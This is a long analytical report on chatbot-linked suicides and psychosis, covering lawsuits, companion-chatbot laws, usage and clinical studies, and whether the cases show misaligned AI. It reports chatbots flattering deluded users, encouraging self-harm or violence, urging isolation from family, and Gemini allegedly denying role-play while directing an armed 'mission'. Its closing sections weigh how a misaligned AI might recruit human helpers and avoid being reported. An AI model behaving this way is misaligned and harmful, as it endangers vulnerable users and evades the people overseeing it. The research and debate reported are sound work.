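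### Settlements, new suits and no verdict

Garcia's case never reached a jury because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it, along with suits by other parents in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). By then, Character.AI had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. A settlement isn't an admission of fault, and companies settle for many reasons, such as avoiding the cost and publicity of a trial. Because the case settled, no higher court reviewed Conway's ruling, which other judges can follow or ignore.

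The largest group of cases is now in California. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court granted a request to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI. OpenAI supported the request, while Raine's father and Adams's estate opposed it. By December, 33 coordinated suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

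Coordination lets one judge handle the evidence and legal questions that the cases share, but each family still has to prove what happened to its own relative. Only four of the seven suits filed together in November 2025 concerned people who had died. The other three were brought by people who say they survived delusions or other psychological harm. OpenAI argues that product liability law doesn't apply because ChatGPT is a service, and a decision on that question could affect all of these suits at once.

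States have started to sue as well. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Florida had sued the company in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Their examples of harm include suicide, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice.

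These suits may avoid the hardest problem in the families' cases, which is proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. A state that accuses a company of misleading the public has to show that the company's claims were deceptive, so it might win even if the court never decides whether a chatbot caused anyone's death.

No jury is reported to have decided a case about a chatbot-linked death by early December 2026. The closest verdict came in March 2026, when a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive social media features that harmed young users, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes. The verdict suggests that jurors are willing to blame a platform's design for psychological harm. A chatbot company could look more responsible than a social media company, because its own model writes the messages, while social media mostly shows users what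 other people have posted. This difference also weakens any defence under Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

### Laws on companion chatbots

New York and California have passed the best-known laws specifically about companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services.

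Both states' laws also require reminders that the user is talking to an AI. New York requires one at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during a long one. California requires them every three hours for users the company knows are minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. California also lets people sue if a violation injures them. From July 2027, it will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

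These rules would have been most useful in a case like the Belgian one, where the app apparently lacked even a basic referral to help. They would have done less in cases where the company says it was already doing what they require. ChatGPT directed Raine to help more than 100 times, according to OpenAI, and Gemini told Gavalas that it was an AI, according to Google. Character.AI displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up. In the persuasion experiments, too, labeling content as AI-generated didn't make the AI less persuasive.

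A chatbot that gave a hundred referrals in a year would look attentive in a yearly count, whatever else it wrote. Auditing a sample of conversations in which users mentioned suicide would be more informative, if the audit checked whether the chatbot encouraged them to talk to someone they knew and whether it kept doing so. One of the most serious allegations in the Raine case is that the chatbot discouraged the user from confiding in his family, which neither law expressly forbids.

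The EU's ban on manipulative AI could apply to such behaviour. The ban covers likely harm as well as actual harm, so a regulator wouldn't have to wait for a death or prove that a chatbot caused one.

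## What usage records, clinical reports and surveys show about the scale of harm

The lawsuits describe a few dozen people, but more than a billion people use chatbots. Researchers have used companies' records of conversations, hospital notes, surveys and clinical trials to find out how often chatbots harm their users. These sources measure different things, and several count people in distress without showing whether a chatbot made the distress worse.

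### OpenAI's count of users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. It wrote guides describing the signs, had outside mental health experts review them, and looked for matching conversations in real traffic. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, which gives these numbers:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number among 800 million |
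|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some users appear in more than one row. OpenAI also warned that small differences in method could change the figures a lot, because such conversations are rare. If its system wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 users who had no suicidal plans, those mistakes would account for about 800,000 of the 1.2 million. The system could also miss people who only hint at their plans, so the true number might be higher or lower.

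A weekly count also gives little indication of the yearly total, which could range from 1.2 million, if the same people were in crisis every week, to 62 million, if they were different people each week.

These figures measure distress among users, not how much of it the chatbot caused. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* puts the number of people with mental health conditions worldwide at 1.17 billion, so any product with 800 million users will have many who are in crisis for reasons unrelated to the product. To estimate harm, OpenAI would need to know what happened to these users afterwards and what would have happened without ChatGPT. The attachment figure is a partial exception, since nobody becomes attached to ChatGPT without using it, but many of those people may have been isolated already.

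ChatGPT has grown since then. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users in February, and OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than a billion in September. At the 2025 rates, a billion users would include 1.5 million with signs of suicidal planning and 700,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have published newer rates, and the old ones may no longer hold.

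### How often Claude's answers could mislead people

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined what the chatbot did as well as the state its users were in. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models rate the conversations and summarise the patterns. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the conversation would leave someone with false beliefs or lead them to judge or act against their own values:

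- **Reality distortion:** the chatbot may lead the user to believe something false, for example by confirming that colleagues are spying on them.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user lets the chatbot decide what is right or wrong, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the user lets the chatbot make personal decisions, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as the chatbot wrote it.

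Of the three severe kinds, potential for reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two each appeared in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health and wellness. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. The overall average therefore understates the risk for someone who mainly talks to a chatbot about their own life.

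Claude rarely invented falsehoods in the conversations with reality distortion potential. More often, the user asked it to confirm a suspicion, it agreed emphatically, and the user built on the answer.

A risky conversation doesn't always do damage. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they found signs that users had acted against their own values. For instance, some people sent messages Claude had drafted, then told Claude they regretted it. The researchers think these rates are probably too low, because someone who comes to harm may never go back and tell the chatbot. The AI raters also made mistakes. In tests, more than 95% of their ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale, but one step can be the difference between moderate and severe.

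The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values, which they often said they regretted. User ratings may therefore reveal harm only when the user has noticed it, which is a problem for developers who train models on those ratings.

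In these rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because Claude had changed, users had begun to confide in it more, or different people were leaving ratings.

They also calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. But the estimate assumes that other chatbots and their users resemble Claude and its users. A companion app, where hardly anyone writes software, could have a much higher rate.

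### Inside 19 delusional spirals

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied fewer people in much more detail. The Stanford-led team collected chat logs from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their relatives linked to a chatbot. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group, and some had already appeared in news stories. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o.

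The researchers read samples and drew up 28 codes, such as one for messages in which the chatbot claims to have feelings. A Gemini model then applied the codes to every message. On a test sample, its coding matched the human raters' majority decision 78% of the time.

Two researchers checked every message the model had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They rejected 12 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 51 of the 133 flagged as violent. OpenAI used a different system, but these error rates show why people should check automatic counts of rare messages.

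The chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70% of their messages, attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in about 21%. After a message from either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Affection might keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed might become more affectionate.

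The researchers also recorded how the chatbots responded after users expressed suicidal or violent thoughts.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts (69 messages) | After violent thoughts (82 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act or suggested help | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the act | 9.9% | 33.3%, or 17% |

The percentages overlap because a chatbot could do more than one of these things. For encouraging violence, the paper gives one-third in its introduction and chart but 17% in its main text. The 17% may be a mistake, since it matches the share of cases in which chatbots *discouraged* violence.

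Talking about suicidal thoughts can help, so acknowledging someone's feelings isn't a failure. It is more worrying that the chatbots often did nothing to discourage self-harm and sometimes encouraged it. But these rates apply only to 19 people, who were selected because something had gone wrong. One of them died by suicide. Like the lawsuits, the study includes no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm.

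The rates may also be out of date. Transluce, an AI research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations for *Announcing Transluce's Mental Health Evaluation* (2026). GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69–82% of them, compared with about 2–36% for the newest models. Transluce simulated the users, and it had to test the older models without the safeguards of the apps most people had used them in. Even so, a log from 2025 is probably a poor guide to what a leading chatbot would write today.

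### Hospital records and case reports

AI companies know chatbot users only from their messages, but doctors see some of them as patients. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 in the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They identified patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, then read those notes.

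Researchers found 28 patients, or about 1 in 7,700, whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes.

In 18 of the 28 patients with harmful use, the chatbot had apparently amplified existing symptoms. It seemed to set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, a larger share than in the other two groups. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Doctors may also ask more questions about what preceded a first episode, which would make them more likely to record chatbot use.

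The true number is probably higher than 28, because the count includes a case only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and somebody wrote it down. The rate of 0.013% isn't comparable with OpenAI's estimates, although Bergson and colleagues say it fits them. OpenAI counted possible signs of psychosis or mania in a single week, whatever the cause. The Vanderbilt team covered more than three years and counted only patients who seemed to have got worse through using a chatbot.

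Moore and colleagues also cite a Danish review of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed.

Reports on single patients give more detail about other possible causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Shah and Morrin considered the chatbot one factor among several, since drugs had brought on the episode. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages over three months with a chatbot that suggested she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with a fever, confusion and total insomnia, so her doctors also looked for a physical illness.

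According to *Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 review, no reported case has established that a chatbot caused someone's delusions. Heavy chatbot use that comes before delusions may be an early symptom of the illness rather than its cause, because a person entering a manic episode may sleep little and write a great deal. It can also make the illness worse by keeping the person awake.

### Surveys of young people and heavy users

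Surveys include people who never see a doctor. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that between 24% and 48.7% of users have turned to chatbots for their mental health. Anthropic has estimated that only 2.9% of conversations with Claude involve emotional support, advice or companionship. Both figures can be right because surveys count people, while Anthropic's estimate counts conversations. Someone who asks for help once and for computer code a hundred times is counted in a survey as having sought help, but only one of their 101 conversations would count towards Anthropic's figure.

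In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025. They used a screening questionnaire to identify those with more signs of psychosis risk. About 28% scored above the cut-off. Far fewer people than that ever develop a psychotic disorder, so most of the "elevated risk" group never will.

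People in this group were no more likely than others to have tried AI, but those who had were more likely to use it heavily. Among them, 22% used it several times a day, compared with 10% of lower-risk users. They were also more likely to regard it as a therapist or friend. Depending on the question, 13–31% of them reported experiences with AI that resembled or might feed a delusion, such as using it to reinforce paranoid beliefs.

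Buck and Maheux questioned everyone only once, so the answers don't show whether heavy use or symptoms came first. Heavy use might increase symptoms, or people with symptoms might turn to chatbots to talk about them. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites some evidence for the second explanation, a large study that followed people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI. This doesn't rule out that heavy use also increases symptoms.

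The same review cites the most alarming survey, in which 14.7% of 3,466 American adolescents said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. These rates are far higher than those in the Claude data, partly because the survey counted people, while the Claude study counted conversations. For example, someone who has had 1,000 conversations, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of going badly, has about a 10% chance of at least one bad experience.

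The adolescents also used many chatbots besides Claude, including companion apps. But nobody compared their answers with the actual messages. A teenager might describe a clumsy reply as encouragement, and some teenagers give false answers to surveys for fun. Researchers could check by asking a sample of respondents to share the conversations they had in mind.

### Evidence that chatbots help

Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a therapy chatbot had significantly larger reductions in symptoms than those on a waiting list. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that early reviews combining several studies have found some clinical promise.

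Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than a case report, but comparing a treatment with a waiting list tends to overstate its benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that symptom scores fall by five points among people using a chatbot and by two among those waiting. The chatbot seems to lower scores by three points, but some of that could come from expecting to get better or from having a daily routine. Comparing it with another activity, such as a self-help course, would help separate these effects.

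Therapy chatbots are also designed for treatment, whereas most people in distress use a general-purpose assistant or a companion app. The trial therefore doesn't show that confiding in ChatGPT or Character.AI is good for people.

In another study cited by Moore and colleagues, online workers struggled to distinguish a chatbot's replies from a therapist's, and rated the chatbot's as more empathetic. Both results measure how the replies sound. A reply that agrees with everything may also sound warm, so a high empathy rating isn't evidence that anyone recovered.

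Still, there are good reasons to expect chatbots to help some people. They are available at night to people who can't find or afford a therapist, and Morrin points to research on crisis lines in which callers often improved while someone supported them. If a chatbot can do part of this, it might prevent some deaths that would never appear in a lawsuit. But the trials mostly measured symptoms, while the cases of harm involve psychosis and death, so the benefits can't simply be subtracted from the harms.

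### Why suicide statistics can't settle the question

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* gives a worldwide total of more than 720,000 suicides a year. In a population of about eight billion, that is roughly 9 per 100,000 people. If ChatGPT's 800 million users had the same rate and the chatbot had no effect at all, then:

800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000 deaths a year

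That is almost 1,400 a week. Many of these people would have written to ChatGPT shortly before they died because they used it regularly, so there would be many sad final conversations even if chatbots had never contributed to a death. The important question is whether chatbots have raised or lowered the total number of suicides.

A 1% change in suicides among users would mean 720 more or fewer deaths a year, but nobody knows the expected total nearly that precisely. The United States had about 49,000 suicides in 2023, according to *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, or about 15 per 100,000 people. At that rate, there would be 120,000 suicides a year among 800 million users instead of 72,000. That difference of 48,000 is more than 60 times the effect of a 1% change.

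National suicide figures would not reliably reveal harm from chatbots. Suppose a third of Americans use a chatbot every week and account for a third of the country's 49,000 annual suicides, or about 16,000. A 1% rise among them would add about 160 deaths, but chance alone would typically shift the national total by about 220, the square root of 49,000. A 10% rise would add about 1,600 deaths, which would stand out from chance, but unemployment, drug use or changes in how officials record deaths could produce a similar rise.

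National figures also show only the net effect. If chatbots prevented 3,000 deaths and contributed to 3,000 others, the total would stay the same, and the figures would reveal neither the benefit nor the harm.

### A study that could detect an effect

Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) say in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* that the real-world effect of chatbots on young people's suicide risk is unknown, and they call for studies that follow people over time. Such studies must be very large if they include users at all levels of risk and count only deaths. The table shows how many people a one-year randomised trial would need in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. The rates for high-risk users are invented for illustration.

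| Participants and outcome | Rates compared, per 100,000 a year | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All users, deaths by suicide | 9 and 9.09 | 1.75 billion |
| All users, deaths by suicide | 9 and 18 | 260,000 |
| High-risk users, deaths by suicide | 500 and 560 | 230,000 |
| High-risk users, suicide attempts | 5,000 and 5,600 | 22,000 |

No trial could detect a 1% change in deaths among all users. A trial measuring suicide attempts among high-risk users looks feasible, because OpenAI's system flags about 1.2 million people a week for possible suicidal planning. It would need more participants if many of those flags were wrong.

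Researchers couldn't ethically give people a chatbot they expected to be harmful. But companies often release a new version gradually, and they could choose at random who gets it first. For example, half of the consenting high-risk users might get a version trained to encourage contact with friends and family, while the rest kept the current one for a few more months. An independent safety board could stop the trial early if one group was clearly doing worse.

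The researchers would need outcome data from outside the chat. They could use the health records that Morrin wants to link to transcripts, which show hospital admissions, changes of medication and episodes of self-harm. The study would need strict privacy rules, and the people who agreed to take part might differ from those who refused. Random assignment would still make the two groups of participants comparable.

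A cheaper study could compare the logs of people who attempted suicide with those of similar users who didn't. It would need far fewer people because it would start from the rare cases. As with the court records, though, the worst replies might be partly a result of the crisis, so the study could only suggest which kinds of reply to change. The randomised release could then test whether changing them reduces suicide attempts.

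That trial would compare two versions of a chatbot, so it wouldn't show whether people are better off with a chatbot than without one. To test that, researchers could randomly offer a chatbot to some of the people already waiting for therapy and follow everyone's health records for a year.

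## Whether the deaths are evidence about misaligned AI

Better trials could show how much harm chatbots do, but people who accepted the results could still disagree about whether that harm is a warning about misaligned AI. Some see the deaths as an early sign that developers can't control what they build, while others see them as the result of a carelessly designed product, of a kind that governments already know how to regulate.

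### Behaviour its makers did not want

Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the best-known defender of the idea that the deaths are a warning. Commenting on the death of Adam Raine, he said that ChatGPT's makers hadn't wanted it to behave as it did, and that the case pointed to a problem of control that would be far more dangerous in a superintelligent system (Milmo 2025, *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots*).

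*AI-Induced Psychosis*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the argument in full. In long conversations, chatbots have told people that they are geniuses uncovering the secrets of the universe. The chatbots seem to have the knowledge to avoid this, since they can explain why it is dangerous to say such things to someone close to psychosis. The flattery went on for months after OpenAI tried to stop it.

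The supplement compares the chatbot to a man called John, who agrees that flattery can inflame psychosis and then flatters his most fragile friends. Those friends might have fallen ill anyway, but John has still behaved badly, and nobody should give him enormous power. This is the best part of the argument because it doesn't depend on proving that a chatbot caused anyone's illness or death.

The comparison is less convincing about why chatbots do this. A person who states a principle and breaks it the same afternoon is probably a hypocrite, but whether a chatbot criticises or affirms a delusion may depend on the conversation around it, as Luthra's tests suggested. The supplement's own example fits this explanation. One chatbot led Allan Brooks into a delusion, and he got out of it partly by asking a second chatbot, which identified the problem at once. When journalists tested the second chatbot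 in a similar conversation, it made the same mistake as the first. That looks more like context-dependent behaviour than indifference to right and wrong. But it is hardly better for someone deciding how much power to give the system, because in both cases the system's stated principles don't predict what it will do.

The companies also may not have tried very hard to prevent these faults. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Joseph Miller, who directs the campaign group PauseAI UK, told Chow (2026), in *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real*, that Google did no testing for manipulation or psychosis on Gemini 2.5, the model Jonathan Gavalas used. Miller also calls Gavalas's case "a fundamental alignment problem". But if a company never tested for a fault, its failure to prevent the fault doesn't show that prevention was difficult.

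After OpenAI worked on the problem, it reported that sycophantic replies in its targeted tests fell from 14.5% to less than 6% with GPT-5. The newest models have also done much better than older ones in Transluce's simulated conversations. Soares and Yudkowsky expected improvements like these. They predicted that companies would suppress the visible symptom without fixing its cause, so odd behaviour would turn up somewhere else.

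That prediction makes the deaths weaker evidence for their view, because the view would fit both continued flattery and a successful fix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a 30% chance to the view that such failures will become more dangerous as AI becomes more capable. The chance of seeing chatbots flatter deluded users by 2025 might be 95% if the view is right, and 80% if it is wrong and the flattery is an ordinary training fault. Seeing the flattery should then raise the 30% only to about 34%.

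A more informative test would be whether serious new failures keep appearing in more capable models after companies fix the old ones. If this pattern had an 80% chance of appearing if Soares's view is right and a 30% chance otherwise, seeing it would raise the probability that he is right from the same starting point of 30% to about 53%.

*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* objects that the book relies on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. This criticism is less fair to the supplement, which cites many real cases. But those cases involve chatbots that flattered people, and the supplement still needs theory to connect them to a superintelligence nobody can control.

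### A product that did what the company rewarded

The lawyers for Gavalas's father write in the complaint that "this was not a malfunction" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They allege that Google designed Gemini never to break character and to keep people engaged by making them emotionally dependent. According to Semafor's *A new lawsuit claims Gemini assisted in suicide*, they say Google did this to try to dominate the market. If they are right, Gemini was misaligned with its user's interests but not with Google's.

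An opinion piece in Psychiatric Times (2025) explains the commercial motive. A safer chatbot would have to be less engaging and flatter people less, which would make it less attractive to users and less profitable. OpenAI conceded part of this when it launched GPT-5, writing that reducing sycophancy can also reduce user satisfaction.

Google says it designed Gemini not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm, but that its models are "not perfect". This defence is closer to Soares's account than to the lawyers', because it implies that Gemini did something Google had tried to prevent.

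The two accounts are compatible, because a company is responsible for what it rewards in a chatbot even when nobody intended the resulting behaviour. A delivery firm that pays its drivers per parcel doesn't want them to throw parcels over fences, but it chose the pay scheme and can see the breakages. Similarly, a company can reward a chatbot for pleasing people without wanting it to agree with a man who thinks his mother is poisoning him.

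Soares and the lawyers do disagree about whether the companies could have avoided the harm, and here the evidence favours the lawyers. The companion app Flourish never pressed departing users to stay, while five of its competitors did. *AI Induced Psychosis*, an online investigation with almost the same title as the supplement, found that responses to deluded users vary between models. If one company can avoid a fault, others probably can too. However, the same investigation found that Claude resisted the simulated users its author had written but not the type used in another test, Spiral-Bench, so a model that looks safe may be safe only with the kinds of user its testers thought of.

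Other writers object to blaming the companies at all. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* points out that a chatbot didn't necessarily cause a death just because the person used it beforehand, and that the same is true of a search engine or a diary. Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, argue that liability could backfire by making distressed users less willing to confide in a chatbot. These are serious objections to the lawsuits, but they don't affect Soares's argument much, because it concerns what the chatbots wrote rather than who should be held liable.

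### A miscalibrated assistant and an ordinary hazard

Jared Moore, who led the study of 19 people's delusional spirals, attributes the spirals less to "the evil AI" than to chatbots' miscalibrated social behaviour. He says in Stanford University's *When AI relationships trigger 'delusional spirals'* that deferring to users and extending conversations makes a chatbot a better assistant. But the chatbot has no way to slow down a spiralling conversation or refer an unstable person to someone who can help.

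Soares and Yudkowsky don't claim that today's chatbots are hostile either. They concede that chatbots don't seem to be trying to cause as much psychosis as possible. For example, ChatGPT doesn't persuade a hedge fund manager under its influence to pay vulnerable people to use it. They disagree with Moore about the remedy. Moore's team proposes better tests, public-health standards and filters that detect dangerous conversations. Soares and Yudkowsky think these would hide the problem without solving it.

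Other researchers reject the comparison between chatbots and a future superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a transformative technology like electricity and the internet rather than "a separate species". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for a broad range of defences centred on society's resilience, with alignment as only one part.

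This view supports responding to the deaths with product safety rules. Dignum, Ericson and Tucker (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists*, say the harms were "never inevitable" and blame lax regulation and an irresponsible industry. A policy summary from Stanford University recommends reliable referrals for users in crisis, mandatory reporting and access for outside auditors. It also recommends that regulators treat therapy products separately from general-purpose chatbots.

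Soares and Yudkowsky would reply that AI fails in strange ways people don't, so rules based on past failures won't cover the next one. Reporting and audits can partly address this, because an auditor can notice that users are getting hurt without having predicted the failure. They would help much less against a system that behaved well whenever somebody was checking. Nothing in the death cases suggests that the chatbots were hiding their behaviour from the companies, and in several cases the company's own software allegedly flagged the danger.

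### What the deaths could be evidence for

The deaths give very different amounts of support to three claims that people often make about them.

One claim is that training can produce behaviour that developers didn't intend. This is well supported, but mostly by evidence other than the deaths. The GPT-4o update showed it more clearly than any lawsuit, because OpenAI admitted the fault and withdrew the update. The deaths indicate how serious the consequences could be.

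Another claim is that text alone can contribute to lethal acts. A single sound case would establish this, but it is hard to prove what the text contributed. The best evidence may be an attack that was never carried out. Gavalas might have died without Gemini, but it is hard to see why he would otherwise have driven to a particular place near Miami airport to wait for a particular truck. If the logs show that Gemini supplied those details, its influence on the trip will be much easier to establish than its influence on his death.

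The third claim, that an AI can direct people to serve its own ends, matters most to the argument that a misaligned AI would work mainly through people. Establishing it requires much more than a harmful conversation. Five tests help to judge it: whether the system had a goal, planned over time, chose its target, gained from the result, and got a person to carry out a complex task competently.

| Test | Most of the death cases | The Gavalas case, if the allegations are accurate |
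|---|---|---|
| Had a goal | No sign of one beyond agreeable conversation | Stated several, perhaps as a character in a story |
| Planned over time | No sign | Gave him a series of missions, but with little sign of preparation |
| Chose its target | No, the users came to the chatbot | No, he came for help with everyday tasks |
| Gained from the result | No | No |
| Got a complex task done competently | No | He followed instructions, but the missions failed |

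### Applying the tests to the Gavalas allegations

According to the complaint, reported in *Read the lawsuit alleging Google A.I. chatbot coached Florida man to suicide* (Wallman, 2026), Gemini convinced Gavalas that he had been chosen to lead a war to free it from captivity, and told him that a medical mannequin in a warehouse was its body. Google says the conversations were fantasy role-play, which would mean the goals Gemini expressed were those of a fictional character. But when Gavalas asked in August 2025 whether they were role-playing, Gemini allegedly said no.

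A character's goals can be dangerous if the user believes in them, and the alleged behaviour would count as misaligned whether the goal was the character's or the model's own. But there is no sign that the goal existed outside this one relationship. A model with a settled aim of obtaining a body would presumably have pursued it with many users, yet Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, who has brought several cases against AI companies, told Chow that the real-world missions made this one markedly different.

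A chatbot continuing a spy story would set a new mission after each failure, just as one carrying out a plan would. No truck came, which more strongly suggests that Gemini was continuing a story, since anyone who really wanted to destroy a truck would first find out whether there was one. Gemini also allegedly claimed to have checked a number plate and identified the car as belonging to the agents following him. It presumably had no way to check, but the reply suited the story.

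Gemini didn't choose Gavalas either. He began using it for shopping, writing and travel planning while going through a difficult divorce. Gemini allegedly told him to cut off contact with his father, as a human recruiter might do to isolate someone, but that advice could also have come from the plot, in which his father was a foreign agent.

Nobody gained much from what happened. A mannequin would have been useless to a language model. Google was receiving $250 a month for his subscription, according to the Miami Herald, and his death ended that. The subscription gives some support to the lawyers' claim that Google profits from attachment, but Gemini could not be said to have sought that revenue.

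The last test is the most concerning. Gavalas allegedly arrived armed and ready to act, and the attack failed only because there was nothing to attack. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* quotes his father's claim that Gemini turned him into an "armed operative in an imagined war". A more capable system might connect such a person to real places and targets, so the failure of this mission isn't very reassuring about later ones.

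### Why recruiting someone is harder than harming them

A person in crisis can come to harm in many ways. They might stop sleeping, give up their medication or decide not to call a friend, and a chatbot can make any of these more likely without aiming to. It can also do harm by failing to object at the right moment. Much of the pressure toward harm comes from the crisis itself, and because death is irreversible, the chatbot's influence doesn't have to last.

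A useful helper has to do a specific thing correctly, and often many things in a row. If a task has ten steps and the helper gets each one right 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9^10). If exhaustion or confusion lowers the rate to 70% per step, the task succeeds about 3% of the time. The helper must also keep the secret, stay in their job and continue to cooperate after something goes wrong.

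The conditions that make people easier to harm also tend to make them worse at helping a misaligned AI. Police had cited Gavalas for driving with an expired licence ten days before the trip to the airport, and he was due in court. Relatives of a person in crisis may also notice that something is wrong. Someone with a steady job and access to important systems would be a much better helper, but usually has colleagues to consult and more to lose.

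Flattery may not be enough to persuade such a person. A review of research on influence, posted on an online forum, reports that flattery reliably makes people like the flatterer but is much less reliable at getting them to act. A chatbot trained to please people may therefore become very good at being liked without becoming good at getting people to follow its orders.

The two abilities still overlap, because both can involve winning a person's trust and isolating them from others. The Gavalas allegations include both tactics. Some healthy people have also acted for a chatbot's benefit over a long period, such as those who campaigned to keep GPT-4o, although nothing shows that the model planned the campaign.

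Court records are also a poor place to look for successful recruitment. Cases reach court because someone died or suffered and relatives found the messages. An AI that had recruited a capable helper would need that person alive, employed and above suspicion, so there might be no lawsuit. The absence of such cases from court records is therefore only weak evidence that none exist.

### Whether a few helpers among a billion users would be enough

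The usual reply to these difficulties is that a system talking to a billion people needs only a few of them, so even a very low success rate might be enough. If one user in ten million could become a capable and discreet helper, there would be 100 such people.

The AI would have to find them first. Suppose it recognised all 100 but also wrongly picked out one in every 1,000 other users. It would then have a million wrong candidates, 10,000 for each right one. If just 1% of the wrong candidates reported a suspicious request, there would be 10,000 reports.

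An AI could reduce this risk by starting with harmless requests and going further only with people who agreed to them. It would also need some way to coordinate across conversations, because even when a chatbot has a billion users, its conversations with different users ordinarily share no memory. Copies of the same model may behave alike, but that wouldn't give any of them a record of which users had already agreed to help.

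The forum review concludes that a misaligned AI could not reliably cause harm by manipulating individuals at present. It finds that most influence techniques have small effects. For example, getting someone to agree to a small request before a larger one explains only about 2–3% of the variation in whether people comply. The review identifies long-term dependence on chatbots as a greater concern, and found no research on whether friends or family can help someone break out of it.

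Its conclusion seems right for an AI that has to win over one particular stranger. It is less reassuring about an AI that can choose whom to approach and try many times, because the average effect can be small even when a few people are very easy to influence. The review also relies mainly on studies of people influencing other people, often in brief encounters.

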